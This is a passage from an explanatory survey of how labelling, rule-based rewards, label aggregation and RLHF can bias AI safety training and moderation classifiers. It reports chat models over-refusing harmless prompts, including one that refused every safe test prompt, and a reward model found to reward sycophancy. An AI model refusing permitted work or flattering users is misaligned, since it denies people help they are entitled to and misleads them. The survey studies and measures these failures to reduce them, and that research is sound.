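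Asking a labeller to label the same items again also can't reveal a stable bias. A labeller who marks every mention of homosexuality as sexual content will get a perfect score for consistency. The same is true of language models that act as judges. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (Lyu and Rahmani, 2026) cites two such judges whose verdicts had a test-retest reliability above 0.95 but depended heavily on the order of the answers.

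Reversing the order of the answers on the second showing would expose that bias. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) describes a study that did this with human labellers who were judging how similar two answers were. The study also included pairs of identical answers to catch inattention. The labellers' ratings were highly stable, so people can be consistent when the task is well defined.

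Reworded items are better at finding systematic bias if the developer compares average ratings as well as counting individual contradictions. But it is hard to write two versions that mean the same thing. Ghafouri and colleagues treat "Rate the harmfulness of this prompt" and "How dangerous is this prompt?" as equivalent, but a racist joke can be harmful without being dangerous. And if every labeller takes "harmful" to mean "offensive", they may answer consistently and still measure the wrong thing. Interviewing labellers about how they understand the terms is more likely to expose this.

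A "no opinion" option lets people avoid inventing an answer. It can change survey results a lot, but labellers seldom choose it. In *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments* (2021), people who rated news articles said they lacked enough information less than 3% of the time. In *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (2023), "I don't know" made up about 5% of all labels and under 3% of US labels. Experienced crowd workers may have avoided it. Labellers tended to choose it for posts they disagreed about, so it can help a developer find unclear cases.

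Deleting the "no opinion" answers can introduce a new bias. Suppose 100 labellers are evenly split over whether a comment is harmful, but 20 of those who would have called it harmless choose "no opinion" instead. Of the remaining 80, 50 call it harmful, or 62.5%. A developer should record how many people chose "no opinion" and review those comments, instead of treating the remaining votes as if they came from the whole panel.

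### From instructions to rule-based rewards

Another solution is to take much of the judgement away from labellers. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI did this after finding that labellers fell back on personal biases when instructions were vague, which could make a model over-cautious or judgemental. In one experiment on replies about self-harm, some labellers favoured answers that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which would not have helped users elsewhere.

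The new method starts with two written policies. One sorts prompts into categories, and the other determines whether the model should comply, refuse briefly, or decline with empathy. Researchers then write propositions, which are simple statements about an answer, such as "it contains a short apology" or "it contains judgemental language". Rules specify which combinations of propositions are best for each type of response. For example, a brief refusal should contain an apology but no moralising.

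A language model called the grader estimates the probability φ that each proposition is true of an answer. The training program multiplies each probability by a weight w and adds the results to the score from an ordinary reward model, which has learned only from human judgements of helpfulness:

R_total = R_helpful + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_Nφ_N

To set the weights, the researchers had a model write four answers to each of about 6,700 prompts. For a prompt that the model should refuse, these might be one ideal refusal, two flawed ones and one answer with forbidden content. The rules rank the answers, and the program adjusts the weights to reduce this loss, averaged over pairs:

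max(0, 1 + R_total(worse) − R_total(better))

The loss is zero once the better answer's total reward is at least 1 higher than the worse answer's. Suppose the helpfulness model scores a polite refusal 1.0 and a preachy one 1.2. The polite refusal is the better answer but trails by 0.2, so the loss on these scores alone is 1.2. The grader assigns a probability of judgemental language of 0.05 to the polite refusal and 0.9 to the preachy one. With a weight of −2 on that proposition, the total rewards become 0.9 and −0.6, and the loss falls to zero. The chat model is then trained by reinforcement learning to produce answers with a high total reward.

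The researchers still labelled 518 answers by hand and used them to improve the grader's instructions. The largest grader matched their labels 93.6% of the time, averaged across propositions, and the smallest only 43.8%.

### The comparison with human feedback

To test the method, Mu and colleagues also trained a model on human safety data. The labellers had worked on similar prompts for several months and had detailed instructions for rating answers from 1 to 7. The team audited samples of their work every week. Even so, the first version of the model refused every safe prompt in the test set.

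The cause was that the team had told labellers to collect varied answers, but not how often to include a refusal as an example of a bad answer to a safe prompt. Only a third of the safe prompts had one. As a result, the human safety data contained three times as many examples of good refusals as of bad ones. This data made up only 1% of the reward model's training data, but it was enough to make the model score refusals too highly. Each rating could have been correct, so an audit of individual labels might have found nothing wrong.

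The team added bad refusals to the data and retrained the model before the comparison. Researchers who knew the policies well then judged the answers without knowing which model had written them. They used 283 prompts that a model should answer and 70 that it should refuse.

| Training | Answers without forbidden content | Safe prompts not refused | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
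| With human safety data | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

F1 here combines the first two columns and gives them equal weight. By that measure, even the model without any safety data beat the one with human safety data, so the ranking depends heavily on how bad one considers each kind of error. The percentages imply roughly 10 unsafe answers and 8 wrongful refusals from the rule-trained model, against none and 43 from the human-trained model. On those counts, the rule-trained model is better only if an unsafe answer is less than about 3.5 times as bad as a wrongful refusal. Safe prompts are much more common in ordinary use than in this test, which favours the rule-trained model.

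On XSTest, a public set of prompts that only sound dangerous, the human-trained model refused 4.5% and the rule-trained model 0.5%. The size of the over-refusal problem therefore depended on the prompts. Adding the rules to a reward model trained on outdated safety labels also reduced over-refusals by 10% and improved safety.

OpenAI wrote in *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* that it had used rule-based rewards since the launch of GPT-4, including for GPT-4o mini. Safe-completion training and deliberative alignment followed. Lyu and Rahmani point out that in all three methods a language model still decides whether an answer satisfies a rule, and that its reasons are hard to inspect.

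### Where the bias goes

Precise rules reduce the influence of labellers' personal views and make some biases easier to correct. Once OpenAI notices that answers favour American hotlines, for example, it can add a proposition about the user's location instead of collecting new labels. But someone still has to notice the bias, and the people who write the rules can be biased too.

Lyu and Rahmani's system shows how an author's choices can produce a bias that anyone can find by reading the rules. A language model records ten facts about a prompt and its answer, such as the topic and whether the user wants a specific method. Eight handwritten rules then turn these facts into a verdict. Under one rule, a substantive answer counts as harmful if the user asks for a method and the topic is sensitive. All of chemistry and biology counts as sensitive, so a useful answer to "How do I measure the acidity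 of my soil?" would count as harmful if the model classified the question as chemistry.

A model trained on these verdicts refused 40.8% of 1,319 harmless prompts that resembled unsafe ones. It had refused 45.2% before training, so the rules did not cause the high rate and did little to lower it.

Splitting a rule into separate propositions may also bias the result. Balagopalan and colleagues found that people report more violations when they judge features than when they judge the rule as a whole. OpenAI also judges features separately, then combines the judgments by formula. Its researchers found that language models are more accurate on narrow questions, which is a good reason to split the task. But accuracy on each proposition doesn't guarantee that the combined verdict matches people's judgment of the whole answer.

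The grader can add its own bias. When many labellers judge answers, some of their leanings cancel out, but a single grader that mistakes blunt language for judgemental language will tend to do so in every answer it scores. Even a grader that is right 93.6% of the time could make most of its mistakes on one dialect or subject. OpenAI warned that moving safety checks from people to AI can reduce human oversight and amplify a model's biases, and suggested combining rules with human feedback.

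Errors can also occur before the grader sees an answer, because an automated system decides which type of response each prompt should get. Human labellers disagreed with this system on about 10% of the prompts it assigned to brief refusal. If it mistakes a harmless question about a religious group for hate speech, the rules will reward the chat model for refusing, even if the grader applies them accurately.

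Developers can test a grader before they use it for training. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) reports that written guidelines brought a grader's scores significantly closer to human ones. A grader can be close to human scores on average and still be biased, so *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) recommends comparing it with human-labelled answers to find the direction of its errors. If all the errors lean one way, reinforcement learning can exploit that single weakness. The paper also warns that a grader may respond to the name of an option, such as "true", instead of the definition attached to it, so graders need tests of wording, as labellers do.

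## Selecting examples, merging labels and training on them

A developer can afford to label only a small fraction of the text that passes through its systems, so it has to choose which texts labellers see. It then has to turn their judgements into training data. Either step can bias the model, even if every labeller follows the instructions.

### A classifier that selects its own training texts

OpenAI built its moderation classifier with active learning, which uses a model's own scores to help choose the texts it is trained on next. Markov and colleagues drew a large random sample of production traffic, scored it with the latest version of the classifier, and selected texts for labelling in three ways. They chose some at random, so that part of the training data would resemble real traffic. They chose others because they scored above a threshold in some category and so were likely to be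 harmful. The rest had scores near 0.5, where the classifier was least certain.

The team compared this method with purely random selection. Both started from the same 6,000 public examples and ran for three rounds. In each round the classifier scored 500,000 texts, and the team labelled about 2,000 of them and added them to the training data. About 40% of the texts chosen by active learning were undesired, against 3.4% of those chosen at random. For hate the shares were 3.09% and 0.17%, or about 62 and three texts in a batch of 2,000. Active learning also improved the classifier more in every category. *Is More Data Better?* (2022) likewise found that the advantage over random selection grows as abuse becomes rarer.

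Active learning is good at exposing false alarms. If the classifier wrongly gives high scores to harmless posts about Black women, those posts go to labellers, who can correct the error. Misses are harder to find, because a text that scores near zero can reach the labellers only through the random sample. Suppose 100 of the 500,000 texts contain a coded insult that the classifier overlooks, and 500 of the 2,000 texts selected in each round are random. The labellers will see one of the coded insults about every ten rounds. They will also label dozens of open slurs in each round, so the classifier will get better at detecting the open slurs it could already detect.

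When Rahman, Murthy and colleagues (2021) collected hateful tweets for *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection*, labelling only the tweets that existing classifiers scored highest turned up less varied hate than exists online. The team instead gathered every tweet that any of its classifiers scored above a chosen threshold, then sampled from those at random. Several existing detectors did far worse on the resulting dataset than on older ones, some of which were very narrow. In one, a single user had written 96% of the racist tweets.

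Rahman and colleagues also found that active learning could recover about 80% of the hateful tweets in their dataset at half the labelling cost. But classifiers had helped choose the tweets in that dataset, so the 80% doesn't account for any hateful tweets that every classifier missed.

Selecting uncertain texts also directs labelling towards contested ones, where the labellers' own leanings matter most. A text may score near 0.5 because the classifier has seen few like it or because people disagree about it. More labels resolve only the first kind of uncertainty, so contested texts will keep being selected. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) criticises the usual assumption that every text has one true label, and proposes separating plausible disagreement from error throughout the process. *Annotator-Centric Active Learning for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2024) selects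 the labeller as well as the text, which could bring in neglected views if someone in the pool of labellers holds them.

A developer can also weight the selected texts unequally in training so that together they represent the traffic again, although this can't restore a kind of text that nobody selected. *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (2021) shows how to set the weights, but finds that the correction can be useless or even harmful for neural networks, which may benefit from a skewed sample when they have little data.

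### When a group's name predicts the label

Early versions of OpenAI's classifier labeled the phrase "black women." as hateful with high confidence, and could also flag "all immigrants." on its own. Markov and colleagues found 21 training examples containing "all immigrants", all from a published dataset. Of these, 17 were labeled undesired. The labels may all have been correct. For instance, one of the four safe examples was a warning that threatening to kill all immigrants would land a person in jail. But a classifier trained only on these 21 examples could label 81% of them correctly by treating the phrase as undesired and ignoring the rest of the text.

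Such imbalances often come from an effort to protect people. Abuse of a small group is rare, so researchers deliberately collect more examples of it, and the group's name then appears mostly in toxic text. The survey *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022) describes how this leads to bias against the same group. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) cites studies that found the same problem in older toxicity detectors, which overrated the toxicity of harmless sentences such as "I'm a gay man".

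To find phrases with too much influence, OpenAI's team deleted words from training examples one by one until the classifier's score fell below 0.8. This cut the average example from 722 characters to 16. The team then checked the remaining words against outside moderation services and lists of keywords, and inferred that about 97% were unsafe. That figure depends on the accuracy of the outside services, which will confirm the classifier's mistake if they also overreact to "gay" or "black".

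To address this, the team used 69,000 curated synthetic examples. Some came from templates such as "[subject] is selfish", where the subject could be a real group or a random object. "Latinos are selfish" would be hateful, and "the black blanket is selfish" would be safe. The examples were meant to teach the classifier that neither a negative word nor a group's name is hateful by itself. The table shows how well different versions of the classifier detected hate in production traffic, measured by AUPRC. The last column shows results with an added technique that discourages the classifier from relying on differences between public datasets and production traffic.

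| Training data | Ordinary training | With the added technique |
|---|---|---|
| About 90,000 public examples | 0.417 | 0.491 |
| Plus 69,000 curated examples | 0.551 | 0.476 |
| Plus 60,000 labelled production texts | 0.843 | 0.818 |

The curated examples raised the score from 0.417 to 0.551 with ordinary training but lowered it slightly with the added technique, so their benefit depended on the rest of the method. Labelled production texts made a bigger difference than the templates.

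The rise in AUPRC to 0.551 shows that the classifier got better at ranking hateful texts above harmless ones, but it doesn't measure how much bias against particular groups remained, because AUPRC pools all the texts. Suppose a test set contains 50 hateful texts, 10 harmless sentences about Black women and thousands of other harmless texts. A classifier could rank all 10 sentences about Black women as more hateful than the 50 hateful texts, and rank everything else below both. Its AUPRC would still be about 0.65, well above 0.551.

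The published templates pair the same insults with real groups and with objects, so every example that names a real group is labeled "hateful". To learn that the phrase "black women" is harmless, a classifier also needs neutral sentences about Black women, which other templates or the production texts may have supplied. Markov and colleagues report that the curated data reduced the bias "to some degree" but still had limitations.

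### Cleaning labels can erase minority judgements

OpenAI checks for mislabelled texts by flagging any label that a model trained on the other half of the data would not have predicted. This can remove minority views along with mistakes. Suppose 1,000 similar comments have one label each, and 20% of labellers consider such comments hateful. A well-calibrated model will score them all at about 0.2 and predict "harmless", so the check will flag the 200 comments labelled hateful and none of the other 800.

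If the auditors share the majority's view, they will count far more than 30% of the flagged labels as mistakes, so labellers will redo all 200. On average, they will relabel 160 as harmless, which cuts the share of hateful labels from 20% to 4%. A second round of cleaning would bring it below 1%. This corrects real errors if the policy clearly allows these comments, but if the policy leaves the case open, it removes the evidence that one labeller in five objects.

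An outvoted label may not be a mistake. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examined HateXplain, a dataset in which people labelled posts and highlighted the words that had influenced them. The highlights of people who chose different labels overlapped slightly more than those of people who chose the same label (0.59 against 0.57, where 1 is a perfect match). Careless reading should have led them to highlight different words, so many of those who disagreed had evidently noticed the same words and judged them differently.

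For *Exploring the Influence of Label Aggregation on Minority Voices* (2024), an expert reviewed a sample of disputed posts from two datasets, one of them about sexism, and judged most of the minority labels valid. But a label counted as valid if someone could explain and justify it, which is a generous test.

A stricter approach is to ask the labellers whether they stand by their labels. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) had four people judge whether one sentence followed from another, and explain each answer, for 500 items on which earlier labellers had disagreed. At least a month later, the same four judged all the explanations, including their own, without seeing who had written them. The people who had chosen the labels withdrew 129 of the 878 distinct ones. A majority of the other labellers would have rejected 236, almost twice as many.

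Software did poorly at telling these mistakes from genuine disagreement. The specialised error detectors did much worse than GPT-4, which did worse than people. The study had only four labellers and its task didn't involve harm, but mistakes and disagreement are unlikely to be easier to tell apart in moral judgements. A developer could use this method by asking for a reason with each contested label and letting the labeller reconsider it before anyone else overrules it.

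### Majority votes, averages and the full spread

When several people label the same text, the developer has to combine their answers. In this example, 100 people rate the harm in each of two comments from 0 to 10, and a rating of 5 or more counts as a vote for "harmful".

| | Comment A | Comment B |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 100 people give 4 | 60 give 0, 40 give 10 |
| Majority vote | Harmless | Harmless |
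| Average rating | 4 | 4 |
| Standard deviation | 0 | 4.9 |

The comments get the same result under a majority vote and under an average. Only the spread of the ratings shows that 40 people gave comment B the highest possible rating for harm. If those 40 belong to the group the comment is about, the developer has probably lost the most important fact about it.

Training on majority labels discards the difference between a 60% majority and a unanimous one, which an average of yes-or-no labels would keep. In the HateXplain study, three classifiers matched the majority's label on about 70% of disputed posts, and none of the changes the researchers made after merging the labels closed the gap between agreement with the majority and agreement with the minority. Some gap is inevitable if a classifier can give only one answer, because it can't match both sides.

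The outcome of a vote also depends on who votes. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a survey of research on labelling, cites a finding that changing the make-up of a simulated jury altered 14% of decisions about toxicity.

Other methods model the disagreement directly. *A Scalable Multi Task Learning Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements* (2026) trains a toxicity model to predict how different groups of labellers will judge language aimed at different groups. Such a model might predict that 70% of Muslims and 30% of other readers would find a joke toxic. A filter still has to block the joke or let it through, so the developer must decide how much weight to give each prediction. The advantage over a majority vote is that the developer makes this decision openly. However, the predictions may be poor for groups with few labellers.

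### How a 60/40 split becomes uniform behaviour

In training a chat model, the merging continues after the reward model has learned from the labels. Take the earlier example, in which labellers prefer a refusal to a careful answer in 60% of comparisons, but vary how often the model refuses before training. If λ is the weight on the penalty for moving away from the starting model (the inverse of the earlier β), the ideal result is

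new odds of refusing = old odds × 1.5^(1/λ)

Here 1.5 is the ratio of 60 to 40. The result depends on both the labellers and the model's behaviour before training.

| Refusals before training | After, λ = 1 | After, λ = 0.1 | After, no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14% | 86% | 100% |
| 50% | 60% | 98% | 100% |
| 90% | 93% | 99.8% | 100% |

Only a model that starts out evenly balanced and is trained with λ = 1 reproduces the labellers' 60% preference for refusing. With a weak penalty, all three models mostly refuse, and with no penalty, even a 51/49 preference for refusing would produce a refusal every time. But with λ = 1, a model that rarely refused before training will still rarely refuse afterwards, even though most labellers preferred refusal.

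Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that this distortion occurs even if the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly. In the extreme case, which they call preference collapse, minority preferences almost disappear. The two starting models they examined usually gave nearly all the probability to one of two sampled replies, so the evenly balanced starting point in the table is rare.

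One solution replaces the usual penalty with a term that rewards variety. Training then maximises the average of r − log π, where r is an answer's reward and π is the probability that the model gives it. At the optimum, π is proportional to exp(r), so if refusing is preferred 60/40, the model refuses 60% of the time, whatever the starting model did. In practice, this made one small model produce gibberish, because almost all possible strings of words are meaningless and the method gave them some probability. The researchers therefore applied the new term only to replies that were reasonably likely under the starting model. This reduced the mismatch between the chat model and the reward model by 29% for Llama-2-7B and 41% for OPT-1.3B.

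Matching the labellers' split makes sense for questions of taste, such as whether to recommend coffee or tea, but less sense for safety. If 60% of labellers would refuse to explain how to make a certain chemical, a model that refuses 60% of the time will usually give the recipe to someone who asks a few times. The model should handle such requests consistently, and the developer should base its behaviour on a deliberately chosen policy rather than on a narrow majority amplified by training.

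### Hidden context and the Borda count

The example above has only two possible answers. With three or more, the answer that most labellers like best may not get the highest reward. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) explain why in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They define hidden context as anything that affects a labeller's choice but is not an input to the reward model. The obvious example is the labeller's identity, since developers usually pool everyone's comparisons anonymously. Others are the labeller's mood and the criterion they used.

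Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a reward model trained in the standard way on such data ranks answers by their Borda count, named after a voting rule. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that a labeller prefers it to another answer. The proof assumes unlimited data, a reward model that can give any answer any score, and labellers who compare every pair of answers equally often.

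Suppose 100 labellers compare three replies to a risky question: a refusal, a partial answer and a full answer. Sixty prefer them in that order, from best to worst. The other 40 like the partial answer best and the refusal least.

| Reply | Rank for 60 labellers | Rank for 40 labellers | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 1st | 3rd | 60% |
| Partial answer | 2nd | 1st | 70% |
| Full answer | 3rd | 2nd | 20% |

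The partial answer gets the highest reward, although 60 of the 100 labellers would rather have a refusal. It wins because everyone prefers it to the full answer. If the developer had not shown labellers the full answer, the refusal would have beaten the partial answer 60 to 40. The developer can therefore change which reply the model learns to give by adding or removing a reply that no labeller ranks first.

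The Borda count also gives labellers a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 60 who favour refusal pretended to like the partial answer least, it would win only 40% of its comparisons, and the refusal would come first. Paid labellers who never see the final model have little reason to do this, but an organised group giving feedback through a public product might.

Comparisons also don't record how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot for college applicants, most of them from well-off families. The majority slightly prefers replies that leave out Pell Grants, US government grants for poorer students, but a minority needs that information to afford college. Including it would do more good on average, but the reward model learns to favor replies without it. The researchers prove that no method can always recover average benefit from comparisons alone,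 because people can make the same choices whether their preferences are weak or strong. They also warn that a system that gave extreme preferences full weight could be dangerous.

Hidden context does little damage if it adds the same kind of random variation to every answer, because the reward model will then generally rank the answers by their average value. It causes problems when the variation is greater for some answers than for others, as it is for Pell Grants.

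### Detecting disagreement in the reward model

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of a single one. In the simpler version, the model predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the probability that a labeller prefers A to B is

Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Training adjusts the means and deviations to make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible. A large σ is a sign that the answer's value depends on something the model can't see.

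The researchers tested this on HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic. Labellers had chosen the more helpful reply in one half of the comparisons and the less harmful reply in the other, but the reward model wasn't given this distinction. The researchers measured r², the share of the variation in scores that the text explains, which was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 when the two were combined. The method had detected the conflicting criteria, but it could not identify the hidden factor, so a developer would still have to read the disputed answers.

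They also tested whether the reward models preferred harmful replies to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. A standard reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful reply in 25% of cases. A version that predicted a range of scores for each reply, and judged the reply by the bottom 1% of that range, preferred the harmful one in 13%. Its accuracy on helpfulness was only two percentage points lower, at 66%.

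This more cautious rule is sensible when one of the two criteria is safety. If the disagreement is between groups of people, however, the rule lets whichever group judges an answer most harshly veto it. This could steer the model away from any answer that a small minority dislikes, including harmless answers about religion or sexuality.

### What reward models take from preference data

*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) studied what a reward model learns from HH-RLHF. The researchers compared two open reward models from the OpenAssistant project, one trained before the dataset was added and one after. They had GPT-4 Turbo mark each conversation for 19 features. Two were the qualities the dataset was meant to teach, helpfulness and harmlessness. The other 17, such as eloquence and positive tone, were ones a model might learn by accident. The researchers then used a regression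 to estimate how much each feature added to the reward when the others stayed the same, which they call the feature's imprint.

Training on the dataset raised the imprint of harmlessness from −0.85 to 2.09, on a scale where rewards ran from about −8 to 6. The imprint of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81, so the final model still rewarded style. When a language model rewrote a sample of replies in a different tone, the odds that the reward model's ranking would stop matching the human choice rose by about 13% if the preferred reply had become less positive. A blunt refusal may therefore receive a lower reward than an equally safe but cheerful one.

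The study's best-known figure is that in 26% of all 160,800 pairs, the trained reward model gave a higher score to the reply that the human had rejected. The abstract links this figure to pairs on which a language model disagreed with the humans, but the paper's breakdown covers the whole dataset. The earlier reward model disagreed with the human choice in about 43% of pairs. The 26% consists of 18% on which both reward models disagreed with the human and 8% on which only the later one did.

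A reward model can't match every individual label when people disagree, so the 26% mismatch does not mean that 26% of the human labels were biased or that the model was wrong 26% of the time. If these labellers agreed with each other as often as InstructGPT's did, about 73% of the time, even a reward model that always picked the majority's choice would disagree with 16% to 27% of individual labels, depending on how the disagreement was spread.

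Revel and colleagues offer evidence that the responses in many of the pairs were hard to tell apart. GPT-4 Turbo had no preference in 73% of the pairs. When it had one, it agreed with the humans in 86% of the pairs that both reward models had got "right", but in only 34% of those that both had got "wrong". The language models' disagreement with the humans may reflect human mistakes, or a bias the models share from similar training text. The researchers can't determine which from this study, and they warn that some of the feature labels changed when a different language model assigned them.

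*Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) also found HH-RLHF hard to learn. None of ten models reached 0.74 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best result rose to 0.84 when the models also received each reply's length, toxicity score, similarity to the prompt and a refusal indicator. But predicting labellers' choices more accurately does not necessarily reduce bias. If labellers favour long replies, a model given the length will reproduce that preference more faithfully. A toxicity score can also introduce the bias of the classifier that produced it.

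### Rewards that expose or block a bias

A developer can't tell from a single reward score why a reply earned it. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) split the reward into parts that a developer can read. They used a language model to turn Claude's constitution, Anthropic's public statement of how its models should behave, into a rubric of 329 items, such as "overstates certainty". As in OpenAI's rule-based rewards, a language model grades each reply and the reward is a weighted sum of the grades, which here cover 89 of the items. They estimated the weights from rankings that language models made based on the constitution, so the starting preferences came from AI feedback, not human labellers.

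This showed that the estimated weight on sycophancy for Google's Gemma 3 was positive, even though the constitution discourages sycophancy. The team could replace that weight with a penalty, whereas an ordinary reward model would have spread the same incentive across millions of parameters. The models they then trained were much less likely to rate a text higher because the user said they liked it. The training used poems and mathematical solutions, but the improvement extended to arguments.

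A rubric can also block a bias that can't be expressed in its terms. To test this, the team gave models a description of a person and two jobs, one held mostly by women and the other mostly by men. They then switched a growing share of the choices in the preference data to the stereotypical job. Ordinary reward models learned the stereotype and passed it on to the chat models trained with them, which also applied it when recommending films. Chat models trained with the rubric changed little, even when every job choice in the data was stereotypical.

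The rubric mostly kept the stereotype out because of how it measures discrimination. The grader compares the original reply with a new one, generated with the person's gender removed from the prompt, and scores whether the judgement changes. This item can penalise unequal treatment, but it cannot reward sending women to one job and men to another. A stereotype could still enter through other items that correlate with it, though little did in this experiment.

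Real labellers' biases are subtler than deliberately switched labels, and they may concern something the rubric covers. For example, the rubric has separate items for liberal and conservative arguments. When the team raised the weight on conservative arguments and lowered the weight on liberal ones, all three models they tested moved to the right, including on topics absent from training. Judges who favoured one side could shift the same weights unintentionally.

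A biased grader is a risk here too, and the model can learn to exploit any behaviour the rubric doesn't cover. Gaebler and colleagues also only picked the best replies from fixed sets and trained the models to imitate them. Reinforcement learning optimises more strongly and might expose flaws that this method did not.

One safeguard is to fix in advance whether each weight is positive or negative, so that no set of preference data can make sycophancy count in a response's favor. The team tried this and got similar results, but let the weights on political arguments take either sign. A developer can see a political lean in those weights and change it, but has to decide what balance to aim for.

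## Auditing ChatGPT's moderation filter for unequal treatment

Outsiders can't see the labels behind ChatGPT's moderation filter, but they can send sentences to the public version of the classifier and compare the scores. A counterfactual test uses pairs of sentences that differ only in the group they name. If "Women are dishonest" gets a higher hate score than "Men are dishonest", the group's name must have caused the difference, because nothing else changed. Over many sentences x, the gap between groups A and B is

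gap = average of [score(x about A) − score(x about B)]

An auditor can measure this gap without deciding which sentences are hateful. But the gap doesn't show whether the higher score is too high or the lower one too low, or which step of training produced it.

### Rozado's test of January 2023

Rozado ran the best-known test of this kind on the January 2023 version of OpenAI's classifier. The test combined 356 adjectives for bad traits and behaviour with 19 sentence templates to make 6,764 sentences about each group. On average, the classifier gave insults to women higher hate scores than the same insults to men. It also scored insults to liberals higher than insults to conservatives, and insults to Democrats higher than insults to Republicans. Results were similar with other templates and with adjective lists of 26 to 820 words.

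| Comparison | Group labels | p-value | Eta squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 2 | about 10⁻²³⁹ | 0.078 |
| Left and right | 8 | too small to display | 0.066 |
| Democrats and Republicans | 4 | about 10⁻¹⁴¹ | 0.024 |

A p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least this large if the group's name made no difference. It depends on the number of sentences as well as the size of the gap. With 20 sentences per group, the same relative gap between women and men would have had a p-value of about 0.08, which most researchers would not call significant. The tiny p-values make chance a very unlikely explanation for the gaps, but they do not mean the gaps are huge.

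Eta squared, the share of the variation in scores that the group labels account for, is a better guide to the size of an effect. The choice between "women" and "men" accounted for 7.8% of the variation, which corresponds to a gap of about 0.58 standard deviations, usually considered a medium-sized effect. The two political figures are upper limits on the effect of party or ideology because they also include differences between labels on the same side, such as "leftists" and "left-wingers".

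Eta squared can be low even when a bias is very consistent. Suppose every insult scores exactly 0.1 higher when it is about women than when it is about men, and scores for each sex vary from insult to insult with a standard deviation of 0.3. Eta squared is then 0.05² / (0.05² + 0.3²), or about 0.03. Rozado pooled the scores for each group, which loses the information about how consistent the difference is. Subtracting one score from the other for each insult would have kept it.

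Rozado's charts are titled as if they showed the likelihood of flagging, but they plot average scores. A gap in scores affects users only if the two scores fall on opposite sides of the threshold. Here are three invented pairs, with a threshold of 0.40:

| Insult | Score for women | Score for men | Gap | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.20 | Both flagged |
| Moderate | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.05 | Only the insult to women flagged |
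| Mild | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.15 | Neither flagged |

The smallest gap is the only one that changes the outcome.

The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, published the audit in a report that also argued that ChatGPT leans left. Readers have reason to check the work, and Rozado released the test data so they could. The artificial sentences are a more serious limitation. Real abuse is usually longer than a group's name and an adjective, and often contains neither. Every test sentence was also negative, so the audit didn't measure how the classifier treats harmless text about the same groups.

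### Tests with more groups and harmless sentences

In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) compared a newer version of OpenAI's classifier with six other systems. They generated 7,668 hateful sentences, some calling for violence, about each of 125 groups, and about 379,000 positive or neutral sentences. OpenAI's scores for the hateful sentences varied more than any other system's. On a scale from 0 to 1, they had a standard deviation of 0.369, and the middle half of the scores spanned 0.747.

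Even a classifier that applied a list of protected attributes perfectly would produce widely spread scores, though the researchers treat this spread as inconsistency. The 125 groups include Muslims and gay people, but also anti-vaxxers and members of the Ku Klux Klan. OpenAI's classifier gave insults to Christians an average score of 0.814 and insults to "woke people" 0.417, as expected if its policy protects religion but not political views.

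The results were clearer for the positive sentences. Praise for Klan members scored an average of 0.03 on OpenAI's classifier and more than 0.99 on Mistral's, so naming a notorious group was not enough to make OpenAI's classifier treat a friendly sentence as hate. But it also gave low scores, between 0.018 and 0.142, to praise that referred to Black people by a slur, so it may miss abuse that is worded positively.

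Disagreement between systems doesn't show which one is right. According to the Annenberg School for Communication's *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent in Detecting Hate Speech*, the researchers are now comparing the systems' scores with people's judgements.

### Error rates on natural text

In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent more than five million queries to five commercial classifiers during 2024. They used four datasets labeled for hate, each balanced between hateful and harmless texts. OpenAI's error rates depended heavily on the kind of text.

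| Dataset | Harmless texts flagged | Hateful texts missed |
|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments: long comments | 17.1% | 25.6% |
| HateXplain: short, explicit posts | 41.1% | 8.9% |
| SBIC: implied stereotypes | 9.0% | 53.4% |
| ToxiGen: mostly machine-written, implicit hate | 5.6% | 33.2% |

The ToxiGen miss rate is doubtful because the paper also gives an accuracy of 70.3% on that dataset, which would imply a miss rate of about 54%. At either rate, the classifier missed far more hate when it was implied. Rozado's sentences couldn't have revealed this because they state the insult outright.

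The group with the worst results also changed with the dataset. Hartmann and colleagues measured how often the classifier ranks a hateful text above a harmless one, where 50% is chance. For each group, they mixed texts about that group with an equal number from the whole dataset. On Civil Comments, OpenAI's lowest result was for LGBTQIA+ people, at 72%. On HateXplain, its highest result was for the same group, at 95%.

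The datasets' labels can also be wrong. When the researchers read a sample of OpenAI's apparent false alarms, they judged 10% of the texts hateful after all and were unsure about another 13%.

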